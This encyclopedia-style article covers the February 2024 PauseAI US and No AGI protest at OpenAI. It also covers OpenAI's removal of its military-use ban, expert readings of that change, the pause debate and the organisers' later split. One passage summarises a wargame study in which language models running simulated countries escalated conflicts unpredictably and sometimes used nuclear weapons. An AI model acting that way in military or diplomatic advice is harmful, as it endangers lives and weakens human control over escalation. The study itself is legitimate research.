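# The February 2024 protest at OpenAI over military use of its AI

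## OpenAI, the pause campaign and the weeks before the protest

On the evening of Monday 12 February 2024, dozens of people protested outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as its staff were leaving work. Two groups organised the protest: PauseAI US, the US branch of a campaign to halt the development of more advanced AI, and No AGI, a small group that opposed building AI that surpasses humans even if it were safe. They wanted OpenAI to end its work with the US Department of Defense and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop. VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed both organisers, described the protest as partly a response to OpenAI dropping "military and warfare" from its prohibited uses a month earlier.

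By then, OpenAI had confirmed only that it was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools and was in early talks about preventing suicide among veterans. The organisers' own allies argued over whether the organisers had described that work fairly.

### OpenAI in early 2024

A group that included Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a company that could take investors' money. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the main reason was the need to raise more capital. OpenAI capped what investors could earn, and the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation. By early 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was also a major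 US defence contractor and resold OpenAI's software.

OpenAI says its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, preferably by building it. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it does most paid work better than people and needs little supervision, whether or not it thinks or feels anything. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "most". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser description, "generally smarter than humans". When PauseAI (2024) announced the February protest, it quoted the charter's definition with "all" in place of "most", which made it much stricter. A system that beat people at nine-tenths of paid work would meet OpenAI's definition but not the misquoted one.

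OpenAI published its charter, a statement of mission and principles, in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it as new on 10 April. In the charter, the company promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The charter does not mention armed forces as customers.

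OpenAI's usage policy, which is separate from its charter, sets out what customers may and may not do with the company's products. This policy contained the ban on military use. OpenAI revises it fairly often. The changelog published by OpenAI (2025) lists a February 2023 revision that merged two older sets of rules, one on 10 January 2024 and two more in 2025. Another revision followed in November 2026. Holly Elmore, who led PauseAI US, confused the policy with the charter for a while. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview before the protest, she spoke of OpenAI amending its charter to allow work with militaries. She later corrected the protest announcement.

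Elmore also had a grievance about OpenAI's board. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Altman had earlier described the board's power to fire him as a safeguard. Elmore told VentureBeat that he had bragged about this power in June, and that by November the board could not fire him. She saw the new usage policy as part of the same pattern.

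The episode supports her narrow point, since the board had the formal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI overrode a safety warning, because the directors never fully explained their reasons in public. Elmore acknowledged on the podcast The Inside View that she did not know what had happened and could not tell whether it was exactly what she wanted or the opposite.

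### Where the demand for a pause came from

The call for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check.

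The signatories also quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. They agreed and added, "That point is now."

Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute now lists 31,810 signatories. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that existing products could stay on the market and most AI research could continue. Only the largest training runs would stop, perhaps those above a set amount of computation. No leading laboratory acted on the letter.

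PauseAI US asks for much more than the letter did. Elmore defines a pause as an indefinite, global halt to developing AI more advanced than what already exists, which in practice rules out training runs that take significantly more resources than earlier ones. The halt would last until developers could show that going further was safe. Elmore accepts that developers might never be able to show this, in which case people might decide not to build the technology at all. She wants democratic governments to impose the halt, ideally through a United Nations treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and she thinks the United States should be willing to go first. Because she draws the line at existing systems, the demand does not depend on agreement about what AGI is or when it will arrive.

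Some people who share Elmore's fears think she is asking for a pause too early. They favour what the writer Scott Alexander called a surgical pause, in which development continues while researchers learn from better models, then stops shortly before the dangerous point. On The Inside View, Elmore answered that nobody knows where that point is, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She argued that governments move slowly, so campaigners have to start asking well before a pause is needed. She also wanted a margin for cheating, because if the world stopped just short of the dangerous point, one group that obtained enough computing power could pass it.

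The technical objection Elmore took most seriously concerns what happens when a pause ends. Even with large training runs banned, researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. The first large run after the pause would combine years of these improvements, and might produce a model so far beyond earlier ones that experience with them would be a poor guide to it. The pause would then have led to the kind of system it was meant to prevent. Elmore replied that a ban on large runs would take away the chipmakers' biggest customers, so fewer chips would pile up, and less money would go into better algorithms. Both effects would make the jump smaller, though it is hard to say by how much. If existing products stayed on sale, companies would still need chips to run them. Elmore thought any law for a pause should provide for monitoring algorithms as well as hardware, and admitted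 that algorithms would be harder to monitor.

She said she would also be pleased with a hardware licensing system that only slowed development, but she preferred to campaign for something simple and leave the compromises to legislators.

### Holly Elmore and the protests of 2023

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked at a think tank. She had a background in animal advocacy and had long been involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Through it she had known the arguments about dangerous AI for about ten years, but she had not worked on them. People in the field had assumed that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians would think them crazy. After the open letter came out and opinion polls showed strong support for regulating AI, Elmore concluded that it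 was time to go to the public. Her colleagues were less keen than she had expected, and she ended up doing it herself.

PauseAI, a campaign founded by Joep Meindertsma, had already protested at OpenAI before the February protest. Its list of protests begins in May 2023 with Google DeepMind in London, Microsoft in Brussels and, on 20 May, OpenAI in San Francisco.

Elmore's own first protest was at Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. Meta had been publishing the weights of its language models, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model and remove its safety measures, and the publisher cannot take them back. Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, therefore called on Meta to stop releasing them. She put the turnout at 25. Matthew Barnett, who planned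 to come, said that he was vaguely against trying to stop AI development at that time, but he agreed with her about the weights.

The wording of that announcement drew criticism too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments to the claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". He argued that current models were far less dangerous than the ones safety researchers worried about, and that campaigners who blurred the difference would look like alarmists later. He also disliked a line that accused Meta of not being truly open source, since the protesters wanted Meta to be less open. Elmore defended the safety claim, arguing that people could already misuse the models and that later releases would be worse. She removed the open-source line as too confusing.

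Her second protest, in a San Francisco park on 21 October 2023, was part of an international day of action. Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, advertised the day as the largest AI safety protest to date, with seven locations in six countries. The organisers wanted to influence the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November and keep it focused on safety while industry pressed for growth.

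The park protest got less press than Elmore had hoped for, whereas the Meta protest had drawn more interest from reporters than she could easily handle. She was not sure why. The Meta protest may have benefited from novelty, and many journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta. She also suspected, with only two events to compare, that a protest outside a company's office made a clearer story than one in a park aimed at a summit abroad. She gave this as part of her reason for going to OpenAI next.

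### The weeks before the protest

Elmore chose OpenAI as a target before any news about the military. The order of events was as follows.

- August 2023: OpenAI announced that it would take part in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Stars and Stripes (2024), a newspaper for the American armed forces, recalled this in January. OpenAI's rules for customers still included the ban on military use at the time.
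- Around the turn of the year: Elmore planned a general protest at OpenAI, to take place about six weeks later.
- 10 January 2024: OpenAI published a rewritten usage policy without the words "military and warfare". It kept a prohibition on using its services to develop or use weapons.
- 12 January: The Intercept reported the deletion.
- 16 January: Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, confirmed the work with the Defense Department in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) carried the news the same day.
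- 17 January: This is the date PauseAI gave in its announcement for the news that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client, citing a report in TIME.
- Between then and the protest: Elmore told The Inside View that the military client would go at the top of the press release. She added that the protesters were really there because OpenAI was the leading AI developer.
- 12 February: The protesters gathered outside OpenAI's office. Elmore had set the start for about half past four, so that they could speak to employees on their way home.

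## What the ban on military use said and what replaced it

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy had a single list of prohibited uses of its models. In the February 2023 version, *Usage policies* (2023), the list has fourteen entries. One is "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Another is "high risk government decision-making". OpenAI could ask customers who broke the rules to change their product, and could close their accounts for serious or repeated violations.

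The January policy is structured differently, with four general rules for everyone and longer lists for developers who build products on OpenAI's models. Under the general rules, customers must obey the law, must not use the service to "harm yourself or others", must not use its output to harm others, and must not get around the safeguards. OpenAI's examples of harm were promoting suicide, developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaking into computer systems without authorisation. Two other firms reused the text for their own AI services. WiredWhite left OpenAI's name in the four general rules, while Lunar AI (2024) copied the whole policy and replaced OpenAI's name with its own.

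OpenAI dropped both "military and warfare" and the entry on government decisions. It replaced the latter with a rule for developers against "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's safety or rights. OpenAI's examples include policing, migration and credit, but not defence.

The changelog mentioned none of this. Its entry for 10 January, which OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still includes, gives the purpose of the update as "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* published screenshots of the passage before and after the update.

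### Four cases under the old and new wording

Military use means any use by or for armed forces, from paperwork to targeting. Weapons use is narrower and means using AI to develop or operate weapons. The new policy dropped the old one's ban on military use but kept its ban on weapons use, so any other military use was allowed unless it broke one of the remaining rules, chiefly the one against harm.

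OpenAI's policy did not define harm. It could be read strictly, as banning only uses that injure someone fairly directly, or loosely, as also banning uses that contribute to an injury someone else inflicts. OpenAI's own researchers had used a loose definition in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), a study of the risks of Codex, the company's code-writing model. The study counted as "direct harm" any case where information from the model "causes or contributes to risk of" injury, and it included psychological injury, damage to property and violations of human rights. The usage policy did not hold customers to that definition.

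The change of wording makes a difference in three of these four cases.

| Case | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Army paperwork | Forbids, read literally | Allows |
| Open-source cybersecurity tools for a Pentagon project | Unclear | Allows |
| Analysis of intelligence for targeting | Forbids | Unclear |
| Design of a weapon | Forbids | Forbids |

The old ban covered even harmless tasks, such as an army clerk using ChatGPT to tidy up a leave form, because OpenAI had listed "military" as a kind of high-risk activity and made no exceptions. The high-risk heading could be read as limiting the ban to dangerous military work, but OpenAI later described the rule as close to a blanket prohibition. Despite the ban, The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using customised versions of ChatGPT offered by OpenAI to speed up paperwork.

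The new wording allows the leave form. An order for missiles is harder to judge, since it is also paperwork, and buying a weapon is not obviously the same as developing or using one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) addresses this by also prohibiting the "procurement" of weapons, and it requires the company's approval for any national security purpose.

The old policy was hard to apply to cybersecurity tools because it was unclear whether "military" described the customer or the activity. If a Pentagon agency pays for software that repairs flaws in a hospital's computers, the customer is military but the activity isn't. The new policy forbids only "unauthorized" activities that violate a system's security, which leaves room for such repairs. It doesn't specify whose authorization counts, so it is unclear whether an army may break into an enemy's network with only its own government's permission.

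The old wording was clearest about targeting, which is where the new wording is least clear. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things that a human analyst might miss. The agency interprets maps and satellite images for the US armed forces and spy agencies, and part of its work is locating targets. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's policy seemed to prohibit this use on two grounds, as military use and as high-risk government decision-making. When asked how the company would enforce the policy in this case, an OpenAI spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

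Suppose an analyst uses a model to pick out buildings in satellite images, an officer chooses one of them, and a pilot bombs it. There is a good argument that the new policy forbids this. The analysis contributes to injuries, choosing a target is arguably part of using a weapon, and the rule about output seems to apply to an analyst who passes the results to the officer. The argument against this reading is that the model only produces a description, and two people make decisions before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's examples for the output rule, such as fraud, spam and harassment, also do not resemble air strikes.

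The extra rules for developers only partly settle this. They forbid "communications surveillance", which probably rules out software for analysing intercepted phone calls but not software for analysing satellite pictures. The rule on automated decisions would apply if the software chose the target by itself, but probably not if an officer did. The Information took the permissive view, saying the military could still use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data, for example.

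Both versions forbid designing a weapon, a rule stricter than most of the industry's. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules of 30 AI developers and found that only seven, including OpenAI, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Klyman also suggested that a developer with such a rule might negotiate a custom contract with a weapons manufacturer. The public policy would then be a poor guide to what that customer could do.

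### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it easier to read. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, since ordinary users all over the world now had its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT. He described one principle, "Don't harm others", as "broad yet easily grasped". He declined to say whether it covered all military use, but said the new policy's examples of harm, such as developing weapons or injuring people, applied to the military as they did to everyone else.

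Readability is a weak explanation for dropping "military and warfare" from the list of banned uses, though it may explain the new format. The phrase was short and easy to understand, and the new policy still included specific bans on payday lending and academic dishonesty.

Within days, OpenAI gave a second explanation, which amounted to an admission that the deletion was meant to do more than tidy up the policy. Felix told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses that fitted its mission. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, updated on 14 January, carried a fuller statement, in which OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. The company said it had not been clear whether the old rule on "military" allowed such work, and that it wanted "clarity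 and the ability to have these discussions".

OpenAI's Anna Makanju gave the third account on 16 January, in an interview at Davos alongside Sam Altman. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, she said the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people had thought would rule out uses that OpenAI considered worthwhile. This differs slightly from the written statement, since a blanket prohibition would have left little doubt about whether OpenAI could work with the Pentagon.

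Makanju gave two examples, the cybersecurity work with DARPA and a possible use of AI to help prevent suicide among veterans. Stars and Stripes wrote that OpenAI had "teamed up with the Defense Department" on suicide prevention, whereas Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) reported only initial talks with the US government. Makanju herself said that OpenAI had been exploring whether its technology could help, and gave no further details.

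The interviewer also asked whether the US government had requested that OpenAI limit its cooperation with foreign militaries. Makanju said no, but added that the company was focusing on American security agencies and believed that democracies should lead in AI. The new policy, however, applies the same rules to every country's armed forces.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The work with DARPA is the easier of Makanju's two examples to check, because it was a public competition. DARPA funds risky research that could bring large benefits. It announced the competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, five months before OpenAI removed the ban, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as partners (DARPA, 2023). There is a separate dispute over whether the ban, a rule for customers, also applied to OpenAI itself.

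The competitors had to build programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it, yet it makes up a large part of the programs that run financial systems and public utilities. DARPA funded up to seven small businesses to take part and let other teams enter at their own expense. The AI companies were to supply the competitors with technology and expertise.

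The final took place in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The seven teams' programs found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. OpenAI provided technical support and gave each finalist $50,000 in credits for its models, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Anthropic and Google gave the same amount. All seven teams agreed to release their programs for anyone to use.

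This fits OpenAI's description of the work as defensive and useful to civilians. A program that finds flaws can help attackers too, but the repairs benefit everyone who runs the software. However, the project was a poor test of the new policy, because OpenAI removed the whole ban on military use when a narrow exception for defensive cybersecurity would have permitted the work.

### How outside experts read the change

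Lucy Suchman, an emeritus professor at Lancaster University who studies military technology, thought the important change was from "military and warfare" to "weapons". She told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense. By "operational infrastructures" she meant systems such as command and control, which commanders use to receive information and give orders. She considered it disingenuous to help with these systems while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, because a weapon is of little use without them.

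Her reading fits the targeting case, where the new policy is hardest to interpret. She said she could imagine such work, but she had no evidence that OpenAI was planning it.

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from safety towards legality. The new policy offered customers "flexibility to use our services as you see fit", provided that they obeyed the law and did no harm. Khlaaf argued that much warfare is lawful, so requiring customers to obey the law does little to restrict it. She expected the use of language models in warfare to lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties, because the models make things up and reproduce biases. Her argument about legality applies less to weapons than to warfare in general, because OpenAI still prohibited developing weapons even where that was legal.

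Khlaaf also said that OpenAI knew the risks, and cited the 2022 study she had written with its researchers. In it, she and her colleagues considered what might happen if malicious governments or political groups used Codex to help build weapons systems. They put the danger in their most severe category but judged it improbable, because Codex could then manage only small, tightly specified programming tasks. So OpenAI had thought about weapons by 2022, but the study has much less on ordinary military use, which is the part of the ban that OpenAI removed. Judging by what she told The Intercept, Khlaaf did not object to every kind of work with the Pentagon, and her employer later came second in the AI Cyber Challenge.

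Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, was less worried about the change. Walker expected the new rules to lead to wider use of AI in defence, but told Army Technology's sister publication Verdict that AI could help military leaders without harming anyone or creating weapons. His examples were non-lethal technology, budgeting and developing military strategy.

Strategy seems out of place on that list. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, reports on simulated wargames in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models in the study, three of them OpenAI's, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they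 used nuclear weapons. The models acted without human supervision, and the paper warns that the details of their instructions probably affected the results. A model that only advised a human general might do less damage. But bad strategic advice can get people killed even if the model controls no weapons, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's rule against harm would apply to such advice.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, called it "a notable moment" to remove the words, given the use of AI systems to target civilians in Gaza. She did not claim that OpenAI's models were among those systems. She also found the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it.

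Enforcement had also been a problem under the old policy, as OpenAI's silence about the intelligence agency showed. Klyman found that AI developers generally decide for themselves what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. But before January 2024, an outsider who learned that an army was using ChatGPT could point to a rule that appeared to forbid it. Under the new policy, the outsider would also need to know what the army was using it for, and OpenAI had given only two examples.

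## The demonstration and the two groups behind it

The organisers scheduled the protest from half past four to six, according to PauseAI, and advertised it with flyers, a Facebook event and a separate website. Holly Elmore organised it with Sam Kirchner, the founder of No AGI. As OpenAI's engineers left work, the protesters pleaded with them to quit, VentureBeat reported.

The protest's exact location is uncertain. VentureBeat and PauseAI both say it took place at OpenAI's headquarters, but neither gives a street address. PauseAI US later called the site OpenAI's "Mission campus", which could mean the Mission District or Mission Bay, both neighbourhoods in San Francisco. The technology magazine WIRED places a February 2025 protest at OpenAI's Mission Bay office, but the 2024 protest may have been elsewhere.

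### Turnout, slogans and conduct

VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* both put the turnout at "dozens". Neither gave a count, and nor did Elmore when she called the protest successful the next day in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, her page of brief posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The only figure to compare it with is the 25 people she counted at a protest at Meta in September 2023. "Dozens" could mean about that many or several times more, so it doesn't show whether the campaign was growing. Elmore told The Inside View shortly before the OpenAI protest that she had "reached a plateau in numbers". Casual impressions are not much help with crowds this small. The podcast's host, Michaël Trazzi, thought ten people had come to the Meta protest until Elmore corrected him.

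There is also little evidence of what the protesters wrote on their signs. VentureBeat's photograph shows Elmore and Kirchner in front of the office, and The Decoder's picture comes from a different protest. The only recorded slogan is "Stop working with the Pentagon!", which the organisers used in their announcement. They asked people to come and tell OpenAI this, so some protesters probably did, but neither news report describes any chants.

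Elmore had wanted a protest that people could join without reading up on it first. She imagined them making signs at home with whatever messages they liked, and going for drinks afterwards. The protest was open to anyone who thought that OpenAI was the leading developer and that AI development should pause. She expected "a grab bag about OpenAI", less unified than the press release would make it sound.

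Mikhail Samin (2024), who attended the protest, reported in the critical post *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had joined after seeing the announcement. Their own aim was to speak out against military AI that might be helping Israel. Samin suspected that they might have stayed away if they had known what OpenAI was actually doing for the Pentagon, and this was part of his wider complaint about the announcement.

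The organisers had also announced a UK protest for 4 pm GMT, more than eight hours before the main event in San Francisco, but had yet to choose a place. PauseAI's list of past protests includes six in London from the previous year but only the San Francisco one for that date, so the UK protest probably never happened.

The San Francisco protest seems to have been orderly. VentureBeat mentioned no arrests and no attempt to block the building. In November 2025, PauseAI US wrote that the protest had met its standards on non-violence and obeying the law. It said that volunteers at its events sign an agreement to follow both standards, and that organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site and assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. Organisers also check signs and reject some, for instance if a picture of blood could suggest violence.

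PauseAI US may not have had all of these rules in February 2024. It described them just after an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff, when it had good reason to stress how careful it was. Checking signs also seems hard to reconcile with Elmore's plan to let people write what they liked. The ban on disruption was certainly in place by then, since she had announced it on The Inside View before the protest.

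### The appeal to OpenAI's staff

Elmore aimed the protest mainly at employees. During the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, many of them had posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on Twitter, both to support Altman and to warn the board that little would be left of the company if they quit. Staff with that much leverage could also put pressure on a chief executive. Elmore planned to quote the line back at them, tongue in cheek, and add that if this was no longer the OpenAI they had joined, they could leave or "agitate from within". She may have dropped the idea, because neither VentureBeat's report nor her own account of the evening mentions it.

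She also thought, though she wasn't sure, that the staff had voted several years earlier to affirm a charter that ruled out military work. She was probably again confusing the charter with the usage policy.

She hoped the appeal would work through social stigma. She knew people at OpenAI and believed that they would never have taken their jobs if the people around them had disapproved. As she described it, OpenAI's employees had high pay, interesting work, supportive colleagues and a public that saw them as heroes, and protesters might be able to change only the public's view. She didn't expect this to change most people's minds, but she thought it might sway a few who were already undecided and make it harder for the company to recruit.

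Trazzi doubted it would work. He said the whole world had watched OpenAI during the board crisis, and the staff had seemed to come out of it thinking the board's caution was the problem. Protesters might just make them angry, and even a hundred people at the door would matter little if everyone on Twitter was cheering for the company. Elmore partly agreed. Many of her volunteers were older people from outside the technology industry, and she didn't think engineers would feel much pressure from them. She thought disapproval from the AI safety community would hurt more, but many of its leading figures worked for the AI companies.

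A comment by a former OpenAI employee offers a little support for Elmore's view. Replying to a separate post in which Elmore accused effective altruists of lacking courage, the former employee wrote that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to warn that doing so might kill everyone. The commenter thought peer pressure, money and status affected even people who believed they were immune. If approval can keep people in a job, losing it might get some of them to leave. But this is one person's experience, and Elmore did not report that anyone had quit because of the protest.

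A more awkward problem for the appeal is that the employees most likely to quit over safety are the ones who worry about it most, and those who remain may be less careful. Elmore answered that little would be lost because OpenAI's safety staff were not working on anything that would fundamentally make AI safe, though she acknowledged that this was only her view. If she was wrong and those employees were restraining the company, a successful appeal could have made OpenAI more dangerous, at least for a while.

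### A pause or no AGI at all

The organisers gave OpenAI's staff two reasons to stop building AGI. The first was that it could end humanity. PauseAI's announcement used two of Altman's own remarks to argue that this danger called for a halt now. He had said that it would be right to slow down if developers did not "fully understand" how their models were getting better, and he had called predicting new models' abilities a "fun guessing game" for OpenAI's staff. This is a reasonable debating point, but Altman's condition is vague. He did not specify how much understanding would be enough, and developers can understand a good deal about why a model improves without being able to predict its abilities.

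The second reason was Kirchner's, and he called it the psychological threat. He told VentureBeat that people would not need jobs in a world with AGI, because it would do "everything for everyone", and that many of them get their sense of meaning from work. The announcement attributed the idea to Kirchner and added that it "applies even if AGI doesn't kill us". In a press release later in 2024, which WIRED quoted, he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in their jobs and in making scientific discoveries.

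But many retired people live meaningful lives without jobs, and people still play chess although computers play it far better. Kirchner said only that people depend on work for meaning "in our current society", and a society can change. His argument may therefore be a reason to build AGI slowly, so that people have time to find other things to live for, rather than never to build it. The argument is harder to dismiss for people like scientists, who care about making a discovery themselves. If a machine makes it first, they lose that chance, however generously society supports them.

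Instead of AGI, Kirchner wanted researchers to look at technologies such as whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. This was hypothetical for human brains in 2024. He told VentureBeat that it "keeps human thought at the forefront of intelligence", and in one sense it would, because the most capable minds would be copies of people.

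Emulation might not remove the threat Kirchner was worried about. An employer who could run an emulated mind at ten times the speed of a brain, or make a thousand copies of one good engineer, would have as little need for ordinary workers as an employer with AGI. Such a copy might count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it was made. So Kirchner's preference makes more sense as a wish for human minds to remain the most intelligent than as a way to protect people's work.

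Elmore also worried about jobs, but for a different reason. She told The Inside View that mass unemployment and social upheaval could add to the risk of catastrophe, even if they were not catastrophes themselves. If powerful AI fixed a society's values for a long time, she did not want that to happen when many people had lost their jobs and their stake in society.

The two organisers differed most clearly in what would have changed their minds. Elmore could imagine giving up the campaign after a real breakthrough in safety, for example if researchers could predict what a model would do from its weights alone, without running it. Kirchner would have had as much reason to protest as before, even if someone had proved that AGI was safe.

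In early 2024 this disagreement was mostly theoretical, because neither of them thought AGI was safe and Elmore suspected it might never be. When Scott Alexander sorted the positions in a debate about pausing AI, she asked him to put her under "stop", given his categories, but she still preferred the word "pause" for the campaign.

The two groups could therefore jointly call on OpenAI to stop developing AGI, end its work with the Pentagon and turn away other military clients. The Decoder reported that both also wanted outside regulation of AI development, although in VentureBeat's interviews only Elmore brought it up. They could not have agreed on what OpenAI would have to show before it started again, but they did not need to, because their demand to stop now set no date for restarting.

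### How the alliance ended

Both groups told VentureBeat that this probably wouldn't be their last protest, but they soon split over tactics. Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law nonviolently, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US would not allow it, and later in 2024 the two men founded their own group, Stop AI.

Kirchner had a background in mechanical and electrical engineering and had worked as an electrical technician and then as a delivery driver, according to Techdirt. Reichstadter was the more experienced protester. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, Farahn Morgan recounts in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

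Stop AI demanded a permanent international ban on AGI, which had always been Kirchner's position. But its slogans were mostly about death and much less about meaning, and one banner read "AI Will Kill Us All". In February 2025 police arrested three of its members, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

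Elmore did not think disruption was always wrong. Before the February protest, she told The Inside View that she could see a place for a separate organisation that went further than PauseAI and staged stunts. Her model was PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative publicity. She had often heard people say they didn't mind vegetarians as long as they weren't like PETA. She thought PETA had moved those people towards its position without their noticing, by changing what seemed moderate. She wanted PauseAI to be the respectable counterpart to such a group, one that nobody could fault.

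For this to work, the public has to tell the groups apart, and PauseAI and Stop AI were easy to confuse. This became a serious problem for PauseAI in November 2025, when Stop AI expelled Kirchner. By then some Stop AI members wanted a less frightening message, which Kirchner resented. After an argument at a planning meeting, he asked for access to the group's money. Stop AI's leader, Matthew Hall, refused, and Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Hall told reporters that Kirchner had also said, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

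Stop AI said that Kirchner accepted responsibility later that day and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. On Friday 21 November, members found his Oakland home unlocked, and he was not there. They warned the police and the security staff of the major AI companies. That morning someone called the police about a man allegedly threatening people near OpenAI's Mission Bay offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors and to take off their badges when they left. According to WIRED, an internal message said that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".

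It is still unclear how real the danger was. In a police radio recording, someone alleged that Kirchner might have bought weapons. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat, and Stop AI said it knew of no specific one. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026 and has not publicly explained what he intended.

PauseAI added a note to its announcement of the February 2024 protest, in which it condemned the threats and described the protest as a coalition of separate organisations. It said Kirchner had taken part only on behalf of No AGI and had "never been a member, volunteer, or leader within PauseAI". PauseAI US said in its own statement that it had been the protest's main organiser and had not worked with Stop AI since Kirchner and Reichstadter founded it.

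Other accounts put Kirchner closer to the campaign. Sharon Goldman (2026) wrote in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a Fortune article, that both founders of Stop AI had been involved in Pause AI. She quoted Elmore as saying, "I kicked them out." Morgan reported that Reichstadter had met Kirchner through Pause AI.

Some of the conflict may come from different ideas of what counts as membership. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations, and someone can join a campaign's online chats or attend its events without becoming a member or volunteer. The note could therefore be formally correct. But Elmore could hardly have kicked Kirchner out of something he had never been part of, and by 2026 she had good reason to play down the connection. Most likely, he was informally involved for a time and never held a position.

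## Why the Pentagon demand was joined to the demand for a pause

The demand about the Pentagon was added after Elmore had already planned the protest. In her terms it was the "small ask", a limited demand that the target could grant now. The call on Meta to stop releasing model weights had been another small ask. The "big ask" is the campaign's lasting demand, which for PauseAI US is always a pause.

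A small demand is often tied to a recent event, which gives journalists a reason to report on the protest. A company's recent change to its rules on military customers is news, while the demand for a pause rarely is on its own, because campaigners make it all year.

### Where the demand came from

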